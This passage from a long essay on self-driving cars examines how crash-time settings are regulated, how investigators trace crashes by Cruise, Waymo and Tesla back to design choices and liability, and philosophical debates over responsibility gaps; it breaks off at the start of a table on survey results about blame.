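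These clauses govern few cars so far. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 as a step toward lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. The change covers only automated valet parking and leaves the clauses on unavoidable crashes unchanged.

The ban on using personal characteristics need not leave children worse off. It applies only when the car must choose between lives, so a developer may still make the car slow down near a school or keep extra distance from a child at the kerb. Developers can therefore act on the public's wish to protect children through how the car drives before an emergency, which is likely to save more children than a rule for the last second would.

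Vulnerability is harder to separate from personal characteristics. A developer can give cyclists extra protection because they have no vehicle body around them. An old pedestrian is also more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, but age is a personal characteristic. The safest reading is that the car may consider how someone is travelling, but not their age or other personal characteristics.

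A neural network might learn to protect some people less than others even though nobody programmed it to. The manufacturer might then argue that its system doesn't "provide for" any weighting. Approval authorities should not accept this argument without testing the car for such differences.

Neither the act nor the regulation contains an explicit rule on whether three lives count for more than one. A car that minimises total risk and one that always brakes in its lane could both comply, although they would sometimes hit different people. Legislators in Europe have thus mainly ruled out certain criteria, and manufacturers still choose much of the rest.

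### A knob for each owner, or one setting for everyone

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that the person in the car should choose. Their "ethical knob" runs from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours those inside. In effect, it sets a number k for how much a passenger's life counts against a stranger's. With one passenger and one pedestrian at risk, the car swerves if

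k × (risk to the passenger from swerving) < (risk to the pedestrian from staying)

Suppose that swerving into a barrier has a 10% chance of killing the passenger, and braking in the lane has a 20% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car multiplies the passenger's risk by k and chooses the option with the lower result. At the impartial setting, k is 1 and the car swerves, because 0.10 is less than 0.20. If k is more than 2, the car brakes in its lane instead. At k = 3, for example, the passenger's weighted risk is 0.30, which is more than 0.20.

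Letting passengers set the knob addresses Millar's complaint that engineers make a life-and-death decision for them. It also allows for different moral views. But the pedestrian's life is at stake too, and the pedestrian has no say in the setting. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it causes. Even a buyer who accepted the blame would be imposing the risk on someone who never agreed to it.

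Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting that minimises total harm. They think this would serve nearly everyone's interests, because letting people choose their own settings creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table uses invented figures to show your yearly risk of death, in deaths per million people.

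| Your car | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises total harm | 4 | 7 |
| Protects its own passengers | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a car that puts its owner's safety first lowers that owner's risk by 1, whatever cars other people choose. If everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 6, although it would be 4 if all cars minimised total harm. An owner who switches alone to a car that minimises total harm raises their own risk from 6 to 7. A law requiring everyone to have such a car would bring everyone's risk down to 4. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants wanted other people to have cars that minimise casualties, which is consistent with these incentives.

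The argument that a mandatory setting serves everyone's interest assumes that people face similar risks inside and outside cars. Someone who commutes by motorway and rarely walks might be safer if every car protected its passengers. That protection doesn't help people who never ride in cars, and it shifts some of the risk onto them. A mandatory setting is therefore not in everyone's interest, but it is fairer to those who have no car to program. Buyers could also refuse such cars and keep driving themselves, which would delay the adoption of self-driving cars, as Bonnefon and colleagues feared.

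The EU regulation already rules out the egoistic half of the knob, because a car set that way would put the people inside it ahead of the people outside. As worded, the regulation would still let a manufacturer offer settings from impartial to altruistic. An owner riding alone could fairly accept more risk to spare strangers, but the same setting would apply when the owner's children, who did not choose it, were in the back seat. A single impartial setting, fixed by law and published, avoids this problem and also works for taxis, whose passengers may be strangers to one another.

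## Tracing a crash to design choices and assigning legal liability

When lawmakers fix a setting and publish it, anyone can check whether a car followed it in a crash. But companies keep most settings private, so an investigator has to work backwards from what the car did to the design choice behind it and the people who made that choice. Courts and regulators use the same evidence to decide who pays, who must change the software and whether anyone committed a crime.

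### Working backwards from a crash

| Step | What the investigator needs | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the logs | Sensor recordings, the software's internal records, the exact software and map versions | The company holds the data, and the car may not have saved all of it |
| Establish what the system perceived | Each object's class, position and predicted path at every moment | Video shows what a person could have seen, which may not match what the software registered |
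| Find the rule or model output behind the manoeuvre | Source code, or a record of which response the software selected | The company claims trade secrets, or a learned model gives an output without a readable reason |
| Replay the scene with one setting changed | A simulator that first reproduces the original crash | Several causes acted together, so more than one change prevents the crash |
| Find who chose and approved the setting | Design documents, test results, minutes, interviews | Many people each chose a part, or lawyers keep the documents confidential |

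Replaying a crash in simulation with one setting changed is the closest an investigator can get to an experiment. If the car still crashes, changing that setting alone would not have prevented the crash. The method works best for the moments just before the simulated car starts to behave differently from the real one. Once the simulated car brakes earlier, it is no longer where the real car was when it recorded its images, so the simulator has to simulate what the car would have seen and how other people would have reacted.

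An investigator also needs to change only one thing at a time. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with newer software, for example, included many changes, so it could not show which one had made the difference. With a learned model, the investigator changes one input at a time instead of one rule.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The most thoroughly documented crash of this kind involved a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). At 9:29 p.m., the car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

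In January 2024, Cruise filed two reviews of the crash with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent, an engineering consultancy, had investigated the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. The table follows Exponent's reconstruction.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed |
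|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
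| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault and a stop | Not given |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. After that it classified her only intermittently, and just before impact it detected little more than that the space ahead was occupied. It had checked whether she or the Nissan would enter the car's path, but not whether the two might collide with each other. Between the two impacts, the Cruise car sped up slightly.

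Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But its own figures support a harsher judgment of the software. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by ordering full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. That is ample time for a computer to respond, if its software treats a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

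The judgement about human drivers is also rather generous. Exponent used a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, added just over a second for braking, and compared the total with the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, this comparison ignores the fact that a car covers less ground per second once it brakes. The Cruise car travelled roughly 23 metres between the two impacts, and a car doing 17.6 mph needs about 4.4 metres to stop at 7 m/s². A driver who reacted within a little over two seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped in time. Many drivers would have been slower, or would not have seen a need to brake.

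### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the aim was to "minimize safety risks and other disruption", and in many cases that meant pulling over. This is a sensible default after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind and can hold up an ambulance.

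The software chose its response based partly on where it located the impact, which it inferred from its tracking of objects just before contact. By then the lidar sensors involved could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. It treated a side impact as less severe and selected a pull-over to the outermost lane. If it had classified the impact as frontal, it would have selected an emergency stop.

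The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the car's position as a stopping place and the car kept driving. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because of the wheel-speed fault.

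The formula for braking thresholds can also test this default. Let q be the probability that a person is under the car or against it. Staying put is the better choice when

q > C_stay / (C_stay + C_drag)

C_stay is how bad it is to block the lane needlessly, and C_drag is how bad it is to drive on with someone underneath. If dragging a person is 99 times as bad, the car should stay put whenever q is above 1%. q will usually be below 1% after a light knock from another car, but nearly always above it after the car hits a pedestrian, even if the impact really was at the side.

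When responding to a collision, Cruise's software already treated everything that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user. Cruise could therefore have made the car stay put after any contact with a person and pull over only after contact with a vehicle. The car would have blocked the lane only until a remote worker had looked through the cameras.

### Changing one thing at a time

| One thing changed | Probable result |
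|---|---|
| The software orders full braking 0.78 seconds before contact | The car doesn't hit her |
| The software orders full braking 0.5 seconds before contact | The car hits her at about 13 mph instead of 18.6 |
| The software registers a frontal impact | Emergency stop, no dragging |
| The map marks the edge of the lane correctly | The car is already in an acceptable place and stays there |
| The default after any contact with a person is to stay put | No dragging |
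| The software classifies her as a pedestrian throughout, but still places her at the side | The car drags her all the same |

The 0.5-second figure is an estimate that assumes braking of 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second lag. The rows about dragging follow from Exponent's account of how the software chose its response, and nobody has published replays of each change.

Any one of three changes would have prevented the dragging. Exponent called the misplaced impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but nothing in the table supports ranking them that way. Calling a fault the "root cause" is partly a judgement about which fault most needed correcting. I think the default that turned these errors into a dragging deserves the most attention instead, because perception and map errors will keep happening.

 

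### The people behind the default

The last step is to find who chose and approved the pull-over, which the public record does not show. Exponent examined Cruise's documents on the purpose and justification of the manoeuvre, but Cruise blacked out their contents, along with most of the description of the software's planning and collision detection. Exponent treated Cruise's safety culture as outside its task, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel did the same with the company's safety processes. Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, but law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

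Control of the evidence mattered from the first night. The police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A 45-second video that showed everything became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert any employee until 6:28. Cruise showed it to the police later that day.

### What followed for Cruise

The police report put most of the fault on the Nissan's driver. Cruise got into trouble mainly for what it told regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, yet nobody mentioned it in the first briefings to NHTSA and California's DMV. Cruise staff meant for officials to learn of it by watching the video, but poor internet connections probably kept them from seeing all of it. The written report to NHTSA also left the dragging out.

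On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. Prosecutors, however, charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The criminal charge covered the report, not the pull-over, and Cruise accepted responsibility for it in November 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if it kept to the terms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern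 District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records Cruise's statement that, with the recall's new software, the car would have stayed where it was. This is plausible, since the recall addressed the pull-over response that moved the car, but it is the company's own account. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating. GM had ended its funding for the robotaxi business a month earlier, citing the cost and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason Cruise shut down.

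### One conviction after Tempe

Investigators and prosecutors drew very different conclusions from the crash in which Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly, and failing to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three failures to Uber's weak safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

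The NTSB's purpose is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Prosecutors can charge only a person or company whose conduct meets the definition of a crime. In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

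Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided whether the car's design was defective. The only person convicted was the car's operator, who failed to make up for the software's faults. She neglected her duty, but she had no say in the one-second delay in emergency braking or the decision to put a single operator in each car.

### A recall for passing school buses

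US regulators can act on how a car drives before anyone gets hurt. US vehicle-safety law counts a fault in a vehicle's performance as a defect, so if software makes a car drive in an unreasonably dangerous way, the manufacturer must report and fix it, just as it would a mechanical fault. Unlike a traffic ticket, a recall covers every car that runs the same software.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains the cause unusually clearly. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, its software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

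That priority had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, making the cars more likely to detect that they were blocking a bus. It took both the old priority and the new prediction method to cause the behaviour, and people could have worked on one without knowing how it would affect the other. The fix changed the priority so that staying stopped for a school bus came first.

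The report also shows who approved the repair. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. Its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release an urgent fix, which reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The report does not name who first prioritized keeping out of a bus's way.

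School officials in Austin, Texas, wanted a faster fix. By late November they had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but the school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

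An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why fixing one cause may not be enough. A Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No" while the stop arms were still out, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five human drivers also passed the bus. On these facts, the query was justified and the worker's answer was wrong, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could make a stopped car drive on.

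In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

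### A jury divides the fault

With driver assistance, a person is still driving, so a court has to separate that person's conduct from the car's design. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. When he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

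The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively, partly because drivers could use it on roads it was not meant for, and had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

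Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw the verdict out, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court used Tesla's share of the compensation.

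The verdict may be overturned, but dividing responsibility, as the jury did, suits these crashes better than the outcome in Tempe did. In both cases, a person looked at or for a phone while the car steered itself. A civil jury can hold the driver mostly responsible and still make the company pay for a design that made such lapses more dangerous.

### Who pays under three legal systems

In the United States, an injured person usually sues under state law. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, a poor design or an inadequate warning. For a design defect, many states expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A replay of the crash with one setting changed comes close to this proof. In some states, including California, jurors may also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A company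 that runs its own fleet can face a separate claim for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

Under a 2018 Act in Britain, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answerable to the government for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this company or suspend its authorisation. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. The Act would not have protected the operator in Tempe, whose job was to supervise an unfinished test system. It also makes withholding safety information an offence, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

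German law places liability first on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it and bears its costs. The keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody made a mistake, except in extraordinary outside events. For automated driving, this liability is capped at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the usual limit. A driverless car also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can shut it down remotely. The victim can also sue the manufacturer, as can a keeper's insurer that has already paid.

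| | United States | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally pays the victim first | Whoever the victim sues successfully or settles with | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, through its insurer |
| What the victim has to show | A defect or negligence that caused the injury | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury |
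| When the manufacturer pays | If the victim proves its liability | If the insurer recovers the money from it | If the victim or insurer proves its liability |

The woman in San Francisco would have had the easiest claim in Germany or Britain, where she would not have needed to know about the collision software or the map. A court there could still have reduced her compensation because she crossed against the signal. In California, she would have had to prove a defect or negligence unless Cruise settled.

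The difference matters most when a company keeps its software secret or relies on a learned model that nobody can interpret. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect, which puts more of the risk on a company that can't explain its own car's behavior.

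### Paying is not the same as being to blame

A car's keeper in Germany or its insurer in Britain may pay for a crash without having done anything wrong. Legislators set this rule because injured people need money quickly and insurers can spread the cost. The payment does not show that anyone deserves blame, and a jury's finding that Tesla was 33% responsible for a crash does not measure any engineer's guilt.

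Someone can also deserve blame without owing damages. Waymo's cars hit no children while passing school buses, so no injured child could sue. If a car had by chance hit one, the damages might have reached millions, even though the people who set the priority would have made the same choice with the same information.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew, what else they could have done and whether they had the power to do it. Blame for the pull-over in San Francisco therefore depends on whether anyone at Cruise had considered that a person might be under the car, and whether anyone who raised the danger was overruled. The design documents that Exponent reviewed may contain part of the answer, but Cruise blacked out that part in the public version.

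## Whether a programmed choice is a human responsibility

If Cruise's documents showed that somebody had approved the pull-over knowing that a person might be under the car, few people would hesitate to blame whoever approved it. Blame is harder to assign in most cases, where an engineer may have set a number years before the crash or trained a network without knowing exactly what it would learn. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anybody in such cases.

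### From design to responsibility

The argument that people are responsible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a self-driving car does in an emergency follows from its design and its circumstances.
2. People chose the design, and they had time to reflect.
3. People answer for the foreseeable results of their deliberate choices.
4. People therefore answer for what the car does in an emergency.

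The conclusion is too broad as written. If people are responsible only for foreseeable results, they are responsible only for what the car foreseeably does. The argument also doesn't establish which people are responsible, or whether the car could be responsible too.

Being morally responsible for something means more than causing it. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets into her eye, drops a tube of poison and kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she isn't morally responsible for them, because it would be unfair to blame her. People can also be morally responsible for good results, so calling developers responsible for a setting doesn't imply that they chose badly.

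Good evidence, such as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with newer software, supports the premise that a car's conduct follows from its design and circumstances. Cruise had no control over the Nissan driver who threw a woman in front of one of its cars, but developers do choose how a car responds to whole classes of circumstances, such as a collision in the next lane.

### A reflex and a plan

The premise about time to reflect comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin's contrast between drivers and programmers in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). A driver startled by a small animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Lin thinks the driver would probably not be criminally prosecuted, having reacted in a split second without forethought or bad intent. Programmers and manufacturers make their decisions "under no truly urgent time-constraint", so Lin holds them responsible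 for making better ones than a startled driver would.

Developers also know roughly which emergencies their cars will face. Lin cites estimates that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. A driver doesn't expect to meet a deer on a particular evening, but a developer with a large fleet can be sure that some of its cars will. The developer can therefore decide in advance how hard a car should brake when a lorry is close behind, or whether it may move into an empty oncoming lane.

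A collision can also be unfair because it was planned. In another of Lin's examples, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A driver who hits the helmeted rider by reflex hasn't singled anyone out, but a programmer who makes every car aim for the helmeted rider, as the one more likely to survive, penalises people for protecting themselves. Lin compares such a rule to a military targeting algorithm.

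Lin has gone further, writing that premeditation "is the difference between manslaughter and murder" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*). This comparison is too harsh for most design choices. A developer who sets a braking threshold accepts that the car will sometimes brake too late but doesn't want anyone to die, which is closer to setting a speed limit than to planning a killing. The comparison is a better fit for a rule about whom to hit.

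Developers have time to think through their choices, but they don't always use it. Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators met them routinely. An oversight like this weakens the claim that every encoded trade-off was deliberate. It hardly excuses the developer, though, because a company has months to prepare, rather than a driver's one second, and can at least ask its own test drivers what they see.

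Developers can't avoid the choice by leaving it to a learning system, either. In *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between*, Frischmann and Selinger argue that there is no value-free way to decide how a car should distribute harm. AI can help evaluate the options, but people still have to choose the values. A Santa Clara University notice for a talk by Lin similarly describes both learned and scripted decisions as premeditated "in an important sense". That is true of the decision to train and release the network, but less clearly true of each manoeuvre it produces.

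### Machines that nobody controls

Some philosophers reject the argument because they think responsibility requires control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with an ordinary object, a candle. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, because you knew how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because you couldn't have controlled that.

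Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which ground is easy to cross and one day drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the vehicle acted partly on experience it had gathered on Mars. According to Matthias, nobody had enough control to be responsible, and learning machines will make such cases more common.

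Programmers give up control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct all of it, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. A system that keeps learning by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker must allow some. Matthias describes the programmer as changing from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

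This describes machines that keep learning while people use them well enough, but the cars in this report mostly change when their developer releases new software. Waymo's problem with school buses, for example, began with a release on a known date. A developer can test the network before each release, whereas the Mars vehicle's programmer could not do this once the vehicle was learning on its own. Matthias's argument would be stronger if a developer let every car retrain itself on the road, but the developer would then have to justify that choice.

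Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may be no safe alternative. For cars it is the main point, because there is usually an alternative, even if that only means letting people do the driving for another year.

One of Matthias's own examples also supports the other side. Engineers designed a lung cancer detection system to miss almost no cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the system's limits, since the programmer was right to prefer them to missed cancers. But preferring them was a choice, much like choosing a braking threshold. It makes more sense to say the programmer is responsible for the balance and has a good defence of it.

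### Killer robots and child soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. Suppose that a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each of them:

- **The programmer.** A machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
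- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires artillery accepts that shells may go astray. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer doesn't control the choice.
- **The machine.** Blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon in war if no one can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

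Sparrow's argument doesn't apply easily to today's cars. It concerns future machines that act on something like their own desires and values, and Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were no different in this respect from other long-range weapons. When a planner minimises a cost function, its developer has set the aim. Sparrow holds that responsibility for machines with little autonomy stays with whoever put them in a position to do harm.

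The child soldier case may not support a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann use almost the same case to argue against one, because most people would blame an officer who armed a child who then killed civilians. The officer couldn't control the child, but knew that when handing over the weapon.

### Knowing the risk without controlling the moment

Lauwaert and Oimann make the same point with a driver who knows he has epilepsy and sets off anyway. He has a seizure and injures a cyclist. Nobody controls the car during the seizure, but the driver is still responsible because he knew about the risk and decided to take it. On their account, people are responsible for a result if they helped cause it, could weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might follow.

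Whether developers are responsible for a failure depends mainly on how precisely they must be able to foresee it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its car fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 10 million miles, and its fleet drives 20 million miles a month. The developer should expect about two failures a month, although it can't predict when or where. Matthias doubts that such figures help, because statistics about a machine can't guarantee that it won't make errors. That is true, and the failure rate can't establish that anyone was at fault for a particular failure. But the developer knew the rate and accepted about two failures a month, and it should have to defend that decision.

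Lauwaert and Oimann are less convincing about who should take the blame. They call the user the most obvious culprit, and count the occupant of a self-driving car as a user. A passenger in a self-driving taxi knows that such cars sometimes hit people, just as a bus passenger knows that buses do. But the developer has the test results and can change the software, so it meets their conditions far better than the passenger does.

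They accept that a responsibility gap can arise when nobody could have foreseen the result, as might happen with some learned behaviour. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. The argument is most plausible when every option would hurt someone and the car followed a fair rule that the public had accepted. The argument would be a poor excuse for a developer whose car braked late because it hadn't been tested at night.

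### Acting together

Another reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that they treat the machine as too independent. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants that automated cars have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but denies that they act on their own. People start, supervise and manage them, so car and people act together. *Instrumental Robots* argues for this view on the grounds that such a machine pursues goals under certain rules, while some authority can stop it or take over. We should therefore look at the people in the partnership to find out who is responsible.

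Nyholm's account describes a robotaxi fleet well over days and weeks. Waymo, for instance, could take its cars off freeways after they had entered closed lanes. The account describes the last second before a crash less well, because no supervisor can step in that fast. In that second, people have only the control they exercised earlier through the design.

Others go further than Nyholm. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. But de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, thinks worries about gaps are still justified where many people contribute without obviously collaborating, which fairly describes how companies build cars.

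### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a phrase that Lauwaert and Oimann trace to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted lights that would have warned the captain.

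Lauwaert and Oimann point out that people were responsible in this case, and that the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what. Responsibility is even harder to assign for some software failures. The people whose separate work combined to send Waymo's cars past school buses may have had no reason to know about each other's part, and if so, none of them necessarily did anything wrong.

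Even when no single decision makes anyone responsible, a person can still be responsible because of their job. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that people are open to blame if they neglect the duties of their role, and someone had the task of testing whether the new release worked with everything already in the car. A company can therefore prevent much of this problem by naming a person before each release who must check how its parts interact and can stop the release. If the company names nobody, its managers are responsible for that omission.

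A person's moral responsibility also doesn't shrink because others share it, even though a court has to divide damages into parts that add up to 100%. If five engineers know about a dangerous fault and any one of them could stop the release, each has failed as badly as a single engineer would have. Otherwise a company could make everyone nearly blameless by adding people to the decision. Kiener's idea of responsibility abundance fits such cases better than the idea of a responsibility gap.

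### The nearest human takes the blame

When many people contributed to a crash, observers tend to blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which the operators' errors received more attention than the systems they were struggling to understand.

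The operator in Tempe, the only person convicted after that crash, only partly fits this pattern. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But it was unfair that the people who had relied on her as the only backup received so little of it.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that the law may require users to watch the road and step in, as long as users have a real chance of preventing crashes. If people typically can't react in time, a state that blames them for a death is saying something false about them, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call a form of defamation.

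They doubt that users of fully automated cars would pass this test. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany averaged one accident involving injury every 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch the road for about 97 years before such an accident. If automated cars have fewer accidents, the wait would be even longer, and hardly anybody can stay alert that long.

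### How people share out blame

Observers seem to make the same mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled by two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drove the car, and the secondary driver could override the primary driver. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine.

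| What happened | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
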